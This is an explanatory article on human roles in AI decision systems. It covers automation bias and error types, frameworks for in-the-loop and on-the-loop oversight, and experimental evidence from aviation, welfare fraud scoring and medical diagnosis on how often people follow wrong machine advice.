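# Human roles in AI decision systems: in the loop, on the loop, decorative sign-off, and the evidence on automation bias

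## What is an AI decision system, and what can go wrong when a person checks it?

An AI decision system is a model together with the people and rules that turn its output into a decision. Examples include a hospital using software to mark suspicious X-rays and a court consulting a risk score before setting bail. Many of these systems assign a person to oversee them, who may approve every output, review some outputs, watch the system run, or only answer for the result.

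People are asked to check AI decisions because models make mistakes, and someone who looks at the individual case may catch them. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether people do catch them. They have found that people often follow a machine despite plainly visible evidence that it is wrong, and overlook problems it has not flagged. People also reject machine advice that is right.

### One claim, from data to decision

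A benefits office might use a model to look for fraud. To find the features that tend to go with fraud, the office trains the model on old claims that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest. When a new claim comes in, the model uses the office's data on the claimant to produce a score from 0 to 100. A high score means that the claim resembles past frauds, not that anyone has found evidence of fraud in it.

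One claimant, newly out of work, has moved twice in the past year and opened a bank account the week before applying. Both features were common in past fraudulent claims, and the software gives this claim a score of 82. The office's managers have set the threshold at 70. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but delay payments to more honest people, and the office has a limited number of caseworkers to read the files. This claim is above the threshold, so the software flags it and holds the payment. A caseworker opens the file, sees the flag, may or may not read the documents, and then pays or refuses the claim.

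Errors can arise well before the file reaches the caseworker. The old labels may reflect whom investigators chose to suspect, and the managers may have set the threshold too high or too low. The caseworker controls only the last step, but the office relies on her to make up for faults in all the earlier ones.

This office is invented, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs something close to it. New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the software, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before the department pays. DWP trained it on past fraudulent claims for advances, and staff review the requests that score above a threshold, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*. The department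 paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment*. Over three years staff reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million directly, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* That figure of 7,000 alone doesn't show how many flagged requests staff approved, or how many of the rejected ones came from honest people.

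DWP distinguishes such reviews from fraud investigations. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's answer of October 2026 that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial in which a model identifies Universal Credit claims for review and staff make all the decisions.

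Real caseworkers may also see less than the one in the example. The campaign group Foxglove spent three years inquiring into a DWP algorithm that scores claimants for fraud risk. Foxglove reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that a caseworker reviews every referred case without seeing the score. Hiding the score removes one source of influence, but a caseworker who knows why the case was referred still has a hint that something about it looked wrong.

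### Three mistakes at the caseworker's desk

Suppose the file of the claimant who scored 82 contains a letter from her old bank confirming that it closed her branch, and a tenancy agreement that explains the second move. These papers show that she is honest. If the caseworker still refuses the claim because he gives the flag more weight than the letter, he makes a *commission error*, which means he follows the machine's output when it is wrong.

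A person makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a second claim scores 31 and gets no flag. Its papers include a recent payslip from a job that the claimant has not declared. A caseworker working without the model would probably have questioned the payslip, but this one takes the missing flag as a sign that the claim is fine and pays it.

Both errors come from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, uses the same two errors to describe its effects. In a benefits office, omission errors are less likely to be discovered. A claimant who wrongly loses money has a reason to appeal, but nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so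 an omission error can go undetected for years.

The opposite error is *under-reliance*, or rejecting machine advice that is right. A third claim scores 91, and its identity document has already appeared in four claims under other names. After a run of mistaken flags that week, the caseworker assumes this is another and pays the claim without looking further. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the rejection comes from distrust of algorithms. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, describes people who prefer their own, often inferior, intuition even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better.

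The same review calls automation bias often the more dangerous of the two. That cannot be true everywhere, because the danger of each depends on how often the model is right and how much harm each mistake does. If a model is far more accurate than the staff, staff who overrule it freely will do more harm than staff who never overrule it.

One person can also make both errors. Romeo and Conti point to research suggesting that people may over-rely on a model that reinforces their existing biases and under-rely on one that might correct them. A caseworker who already distrusts people who move often will find it easy to accept the flag on the first claim, but he may dismiss an equally high score for someone who has lived at one address for twenty years.

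### When following the machine is reasonable

Agreeing with a model doesn't prove that a person is biased toward it. Suppose a model flags 100 claims as fraudulent and 90 of them are. A caseworker who refuses all 100 without reading them is right 90 times. A colleague who reads every file carefully will also agree with about 90 of the flags, so their records look similar. The difference is in the ten honest claims, which the first caseworker refuses and the second mostly approves. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from the cases the model got wrong.

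Romeo and Conti similarly describe appropriate reliance as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not when it isn't. Nobody can do this perfectly. The caseworker, for example, doesn't know which ten flags are wrong until she checks, and checking takes time. If the flags are nearly always right and testing one takes an hour, skipping some of the reading may be defensible, even though it will occasionally cause a commission error. One such error is therefore weak evidence of bias. The evidence is stronger when the person followed the machine even though the information that exposed the mistake was reliable, close at hand and quick to consult.

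Some researchers use a stricter test. They ask for the person's own judgement, then show the machine's output, and count only the cases where the person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI assistance in pathology, adopts this measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, on the grounds that it separates automation bias from other errors of thinking. But the test can't detect bias when the person sees the output before forming a judgement. In the benefits office, the flag is already on the screen when the caseworker opens the file, so the test would record no bias however often she followed a wrong flag.

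Automation bias also differs from *complacency*, which is reduced checking of a system that is usually right. A caseworker who has stopped opening the attachments on unflagged claims is complacent, even on a day when all those claims are honest. One who reads the bank's letter and still refuses the claim has checked, but shows automation bias. The two are harder to distinguish in data, because a researcher often sees only that someone missed a problem, not whether they looked. Romeo and Conti, who use the terms interchangeably, report that researchers disagree about whether the two are separate phenomena.

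They also cite earlier reviews which found that users trust a system more, and examine its output less critically, when it is more accurate. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its users may be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

### The cockpit experiments

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. The industry and its regulators had automated cockpits partly to reduce pilot error. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to study the new errors that automation might introduce.

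Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five indicators of an engine fire besides an alert message. During the flight, the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message is not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

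Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This suggests that asking reviewers what they checked is a poor way to find out.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) directly compared performance on the same tasks with and without a computer aid. Half of the 80 students in the study had the aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each.

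The aid announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

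Reasonable trust does not explain this well, because the instruments that contradicted the aid were on the same screen and the students knew them to be infallible. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability: their average estimates were between 81% and 82%, and the actual figure was 94%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

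The published paper's abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it. Skitka's fuller figures show that this was true only when the aid failed, and that the aided students did better over the whole experiment. The middle row below follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Events | Correct, with the aid | Correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
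| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it did not. At those rates, it would have stopped being worth having once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people kept using it the same way. This calculation treats every event as equally important, but in cockpits and benefits offices some events matter more than others. The unaided students' near-perfect score on the twelve events was also partly due to lenient marking, because any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing on the unannounced events.

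These were students earning course credit on a desktop simulator, with nothing at stake and an aid far simpler than today's models. But the errors recurred in a second experiment, in which Skitka tested 144 students on a similar task, some alone and some in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference.

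### How strong the evidence is now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency of users to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and treats it as a risk to human autonomy. The report synthesises research on advanced AI, with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

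Bengio and colleagues treat both omission and commission errors as demonstrated in aviation and monitoring tasks. They are more cautious about AI, writing that there is evidence of automation bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias's size and persistence "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". They add that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The studies they cite include an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

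They also group a different kind of finding under the term. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. A caseworker can't check an opinion against a bank letter in the file, so the result has little bearing on whether a caseworker would catch a wrong flag.

Bengio and colleagues also see "major evidence gaps" across the subject of AI and human autonomy. Researchers have limited access to data on how people use real systems, and few studies follow users for long. Wrong outputs are also far easier to count in a laboratory. Skitka and her colleagues knew where all twelve of the aid's failures were because they had planted them. A benefits office has no such list of its model's mistakes, and to make one it would have to reinvestigate a sample of its claims, including ones the model never flagged.

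## What roles can the person hold?

The caseworker in the benefits office decides every claim herself, and no claim is paid or refused until she does. The office could change her role without changing the model. It could have the software refuse high-scoring claims unless she objects within five days, or have the software decide every claim while she reviews a sample of the decisions on Fridays. Her screen might look much the same in all three arrangements, but the mistakes she could prevent would differ.

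### From ten levels to three loops

Engineers have long described such arrangements as steps on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and set out ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They rated each stage of a task separately, so a system could gather information automatically and still leave the choice of action to a person. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it.

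Shneiderman (2020) rejects the idea that more automation means less human control. He rates the two separately instead of on a single scale, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. In the benefits office, software might score every claim automatically but let the caseworker see which facts raised the score, correct any that are wrong, and reverse the result.

Three shorter terms have an especially long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the difference between them matters there because it bears on whether a use of force is lawful. A person *in the loop* takes part in the decision, like a commander who accepts or rejects a target that software has recommended. A person *on the loop* oversees a system that acts on its own. By 2016 more than thirty countries had air, rocket and missile defences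 with an on-the-loop mode, according to a count cited by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) in *Humans in the Loop*. When the human is *out of the loop* (or off it), nobody takes part in the decision or oversees the system.

Outside the military, people use the terms loosely. Baum and Laux observe that computer scientists use "in the loop" for both someone who labels training examples for a model and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, and acknowledge that this includes people others would place on the loop. Under their definition, the caseworker with five days to object is in the loop, while Baum and Laux would place her on the loop.

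### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what would happen without the person. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this role *constitutive* and compare it to a gate. Someone is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. They call this role *corrective* and compare it to a switch.

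One way to tell them apart is to imagine the caseworker off sick for a week. If claims wait until she returns, she is a gate, but if decisions go out as usual, she is at most a switch.

On the older scale, the line between the two falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves it. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. On the scale this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because the person's silence now lets the decision through instead of blocking it. If a caseworker is absent, an honest claimant is left waiting for money at level 5, while at level 6 a wrong refusal takes effect. Neither arrangement is always safer, since in some systems delay does more harm than the occasional wrong decision.

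A person who acts as a switch can also become necessary to a particular outcome. If the caseworker vetoes a refusal, that claimant's payment depends on her, even though the office could have processed the claim without her. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish a person's role in the process from their part in a particular outcome.

They also distinguish three ways of being on the loop, according to when the person can act:

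- In the *synchronous* mode, the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, usually by watching the system live.
- In the *asynchronous* mode, the person reads logs or audits afterwards. A caseworker who finds a run of bad refusals on Friday can get the threshold changed for next week's claims.
- In the *anticipatory* mode, the person sets limits in advance, for example by barring the software from stopping payments to families with young children.

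Review is synchronous rather than asynchronous if a correction can still affect the decision at hand, however long the review takes. Baum and Laux therefore count a batch review before release as synchronous. Their example, decisions "released only after batch review", fits badly with their definitions. If nothing goes out until someone has reviewed the batch, that person is a gate. The reviewer is a switch only if the batch goes out at a set hour whether or not anyone has read it.

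The anticipatory mode resembles ordinary design, since every design choice limits what a system can do later. Baum and Laux use the term only when the limits apply to a live process in a particular setting and the person can revise them after seeing how they work. They think this mode may still work for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to react to each step.

### Four jobs in the benefits office

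We can't tell much about what a person needs to do the job from whether they are a gate or a switch. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. These conditions require different things in different jobs. An example is the earlier case of the honest claimant who scored 82, whose bank letter and tenancy agreement explain what the software flagged as suspicious.

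An *approver* must consent to each output before it takes effect. The software drafts a refusal letter, which goes out only if the caseworker signs it. She needs to know that a score of 82 means the case resembles past frauds, not that there is evidence of fraud. She also needs the documents themselves, time to read them, and the freedom to withhold her signature without justifying herself to a manager each time. Her typical failure is to sign out of habit, because the drafts are usually right.

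A *reviewer* examines selected, flagged or contested outputs and may correct them. Here the office pays low-scoring claims automatically and sends the caseworker the claims above 70, along with any appeals. She needs to know why a case reached her and to see evidence the model lacked, such as the bank's letter. She must be able to change the result herself, because sending the case back to the same software would probably produce the same answer. Her typical failure is to miss errors in claims that are never sent to her, such as the low-scoring claim with an undeclared payslip.

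The reviewer fits Baum and Laux's scheme only if one treats flagged and unflagged claims as two processes. She is then a gate for the flagged claims and has no part in the rest. If one counts all the office's claims as a single process, she is neither a gate, because most go through without her, nor a switch, because the flagged ones stop until she acts. An appeal needs separate treatment, since by then the claimant has lost the money. It is probably simplest to regard the appeal as a new decision, for which the reviewer is the gate.

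A *monitor* watches a running system and can intervene. Suppose the software decides 4,000 claims a day and normally refuses about 6% of them, and one morning the monitor sees the refusal rate reach 19%. She needs to know what a normal day looks like, and she must be able to pause the software before the refusals go out. She cannot help the claimant who scored 82, because one case among thousands doesn't noticeably change the refusal rate. She typically fails by losing attention during the long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

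A *liability holder* answers legally or professionally for the outcome, whether or not they could change it. This might be the head of an office whose name is printed on every refusal but who has read none of the files. Crootof and colleagues write that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An organisation can assign the liability without providing any of these. Typically, the liability holder then takes the blame for an error they could not have prevented.

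### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose an approver signs 300 refusals a day and has never declined to sign one. Under Baum and Laux's definition she is in the loop, because no refusal takes effect without her signature. Her being in the loop doesn't establish whether her sign-off is decorative. That would take evidence of how she treats incorrect drafts.

Baum and Laux reserve the term *human oversight* for a more demanding role. A human overseer is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They also hold that oversight is always a role on the loop. They would say that an approver who reduces risk by reading every file and stopping the bad refusals holds two roles at once, operating the process and overseeing it.

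Another hard case is a monitor who watches for a year and never intervenes. If no decision needed her agreement, she made no difference to any of them. Baum and Laux still place her on the loop because she could have intervened, and they argue that her watching has value because she would have stopped a defective decision. But she could have done so only if she was paying attention. The office's records would look the same if she had slept through the year, so the office would have to find or plant some mistakes to learn whether she offers any protection.

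A driver can hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, so she has no live role in it, but she has anticipatory influence if she can adjust how readily the car brakes. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about lifts. The passenger is in the loop if the lift's task includes choosing the floor, but nobody is if the task is only to move the lift to the requested floor. Asking whether a whole product has a human in the loop therefore makes little sense without specifying the decision.

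Holding two roles can also create a conflict. Suppose the caseworker approves claims, and the office also relies on her to notice if the model gets worse. If she has been following wrong flags, the office may take an experienced caseworker's record of agreeing with the model as a sign that the model works. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent look for patterns across many decisions, or showing the caseworker where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark. They expect these measures to reduce the conflict but not remove it.

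Even a person with a single role may not judge independently of the machine. Baum and Laux distinguish a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning, from an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger developed over long use of an early-warning system. The clinician can override the system, but she judges it partly by what she learned from it. A caseworker who has read flagged files for three years may have the same difficulty, and hiding the flag from her would not restore the judgement she had before she started.

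### Nine reasons to involve a person

The four roles describe what a person does, but not why an organisation or legislator wants a person there. Crootof and colleagues list nine functions that people serve in AI decision systems, and one person often serves several at once. The examples in the right-hand column apply their list to the benefits office.

| Function | What the person is there to do | Example in the benefits office |
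|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Reads the bank's letter and pays the claim |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Pauses the software after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains a refusal by pointing to the documents |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Hears the claimant before stopping her income |
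| Accountability | Answer for the result | Signs as the responsible officer |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Appears in the office's policy as its human check |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Can issue only forty refusals a day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Stays in post under a union agreement |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Enters the claimant's answers and explains the result |

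Several of these roles have little to do with accuracy. A regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require a person to approve each trade simply to slow trading down. Another role is to protect dignity, on the argument that people are reduced to their data when a machine makes important decisions about them. Crootof and colleagues report that some scholars find this view outdated. They consider a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human reviewer matters because she can consider context or let the claimant object. On that version, having a caseworker who can do neither doesn't make the process more dignified.

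The evidence on justification is mixed. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether the data had been collected for that decision or bought from a third party. A human explanation may also make a decision seem more legitimate without being true. If the caseworker doesn't know why the model scored a claim at 82, any reasons she gives for the score are guesses.

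Each function requires different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to absorb liability needs neither. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state what the person is for, since otherwise nobody can judge whether the arrangement works. Doing so would also expose conflicts between goals. For example, keeping doctors in a process to protect their jobs may harm patients if the doctors add errors, and professions that want to protect jobs can easily argue that they are needed to catch mistakes.

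"Humans in the Loop" warns mainly against what it calls the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that a machine handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so they add a person and expect the best of both. The combined system then has faults that neither had alone. For example, a self-driving car may follow a motorway well but fail to identify debris, so it seems sensible to hand control to the driver when debris appears. But American safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, which is too late for the driver's better judgement to help.

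The person may also depend on the machine for her view of the situation. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators took actions that uncovered the reactor core. Their instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core. A caseworker who sees only the fields the software displays is in a similar position.

Crootof and colleagues also describe a case in which human review seems to have reduced false accusations but still let many through. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not respond, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in other ways,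 so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

### Which answers can change the result?

An office can also make a person look more involved than she is by asking her questions that don't affect the decision. Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to detect this, using ideas from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. They treat the decision system as an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle, here the person) a question and continue with the answer. They do not assume that her answers are right, or even consistent.

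Only a *real query*, a question whose answer affects which final results are possible, counts as involvement. If the software prompts a caseworker to rate a claimant's cooperation from 1 to 5 but refuses the claim whatever she enters, the question is not a real query. Nor does it become one because she can stop the program without a result.

Chiodo and colleagues then sort set-ups by how many real queries they contain, and illustrate them with a route planner:

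- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The planner offers one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In mathematical terms the program computes a *total function*: it produces an output for every input by itself.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a *many-one reduction*, in which the program turns the whole problem into a single question and the answer to that question is the final result.
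- In *involved interaction* there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, choosing each question in light of the last answer. It may end by suggesting the train. This corresponds to a *Turing reduction*, in which the program can consult the oracle as often as it needs to.

Under this scheme, an inspector can examine the software rather than the job description and ask which of the caseworker's answers could have changed the outcome. The number of questions alone is a poor guide. Mathematically, twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are almost the same as one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options, or just over a million. But a person can answer twenty questions and cannot read a million options, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people don't behave like abstract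 oracles.

The scheme also separates roles that the distinction between gate and switch groups together. Baum and Laux would place an approver who can only sign a drafted refusal or leave it unsigned in the loop, because no refusal takes effect without her. Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor, because she can block the refusal but cannot produce any other decision. If the office gives her a second button that pays the claim, her role becomes endpoint action in their scheme, but she remains a gate in Baum and Laux's. An office designing her job needs to know both whether a decision could happen without her, as Baum and Laux ask, and whether she can affect what it is, as Chiodo and colleagues ask.

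Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, arguing that it gives people more chances to apply their values and notice faults, and that people can learn something about what the program is doing from each question. Their argument is theoretical, and they also name drawbacks. Long exchanges tire people, and the more often person and program hand work back and forth, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused a bad decision. It is also difficult to establish which type a real system belongs to, because one must show that no simpler set-up would give the same results. The classification does not measure the quality of the answers, so a caseworker who answers every real query without opening the file still counts as fully involved.

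## How often do clinicians follow a wrong recommendation?

Medicine is well suited to studying this question because researchers can often establish the correct diagnosis independently, from a tissue sample or years of follow-up. They can then knowingly show clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it. The published figures vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

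*Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (online 2011, print 2012), gathered earlier studies of software that advises clinicians. Most found better performance overall, but the reviewers warned that people often failed to recognise the new errors such software can introduce. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, clinicians in the reviewed studies abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7%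 and 19.8%.

These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists never read without the AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Wrong suggestions may have lowered one figure, but correct ones may also have raised the other.

### Counting right answers that turn wrong

The stricter test described earlier avoids this problem because it counts only cases in which clinicians abandon a correct first answer for wrong advice. Researchers call such a case a *negative consultation*. In a *positive consultation*, correct advice leads the clinician to change a wrong first answer to the right one.

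Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients alone and gets 80 right. She then sees the software's answers, 20 of which are wrong. Her own answer was right for 15 of those 20 patients, but she abandons it for six of them, and these six cases are called negative consultations. The software is right about 15 of the 20 patients she first got wrong, and she accepts nine of these corrections. She ends up with 83 right answers, three more than she got alone.

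Her negative consultation rate is 6% across all 100 patients, but 40% across the 15 on whom the software could have misled her. The first figure would fall to about 3% if the software made half as many mistakes, even if she were just as easily misled. She corrects nine of the software's 20 wrong outputs, so her catch rate is 45%.

The choice matters most when the software is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 ear images, then diagnosed the same images three months later with help from a model that was right about 95 of them. Their accuracy on the main diagnosis rose from 64% to 90%. Across 1,300 diagnoses, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

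Automation bias could explain at most 13 of the 46 changes from a correct answer to a wrong one. In those 13, the model contradicted the clinician's correct answer and the clinician gave it up. In the other 33, the model had agreed with the correct answer and the clinician switched anyway, probably because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice. The 13 cases make up only 1% of all diagnoses, but the model was wrong about only five images, which gave the 13 clinicians at most 65 chances to be misled. They gave up a correct answer on at least a fifth of those.

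The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had a much less reliable model. In this experiment, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first without the model and then, two weeks later, with its estimates on the screen. The model's cell counts were well off on about half of the images. These were the model's own errors, not ones the researchers had planted. They had trained it on one collection of images and also used it on others.

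An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test requires at least 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the model's side of that threshold. They corrected an error in 29 cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38, so the negative consultation rate was about 7% of all assisted estimates.

The paper concludes that AI support generally improved performance, and on average the experts' estimates did move closer to the true percentage. But when experts switched to the model's answer on whether a sample had enough tumour cells for the test, the changes did slightly more harm than good. Some of the 38 may again be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who first said 27% could easily say 23% two weeks later without any advice. A second unaided reading would have shown how often that happens.

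### Moving part of the way

Wrong advice can also shift a judgement without reversing it. Psychologists call it *anchoring* when people give too much weight to one piece of information, typically the first they receive. A common way to measure the influence of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the model's is 40% and her final estimate is 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its answer.

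With a related statistical model, *Stuck on Suggestions* put the weight of the AI's estimate at 0.44 and that of the expert's own first estimate at 0.55. The AI's weight isn't obviously too high, since moving halfway towards independent advice is often sensible. It was 0.74 when the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could partly tell good advice from bad but, more worryingly, they still moved towards the worse estimates. The advice may not have caused all of that movement, because both estimates were based on the same image and a second look might have taken the expert in the same direction.

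For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. With this limit, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the limit, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

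### When the software marks nothing

Pathologists can disagree with the estimate they see, but when software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to question.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with commercial AI software. The researchers had chosen cases on which the software often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

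On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity, or the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. A typical reader found five or six of the 14 instead of ten. These were omission errors by people who had shown they could find many of the same cancers unaided.

False marks did not have the same effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the software marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram without AI, but only two did with it, even though the AI had put three false marks on the images. Readers can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but they have to find an unmarked cancer themselves.

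Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. The eye-tracking gives some evidence against this. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), report that the readers' visual search changed only where the software was wrong. But the changes were small. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times a second without it.

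*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The same habit could lead them to miss a cancer in an area the software left unmarked.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But more sensitive software usually produces more marks, which take time to check. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

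### Does training or experience help?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which suggestions. They gave credit for the reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis.

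The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with some faulty advice.

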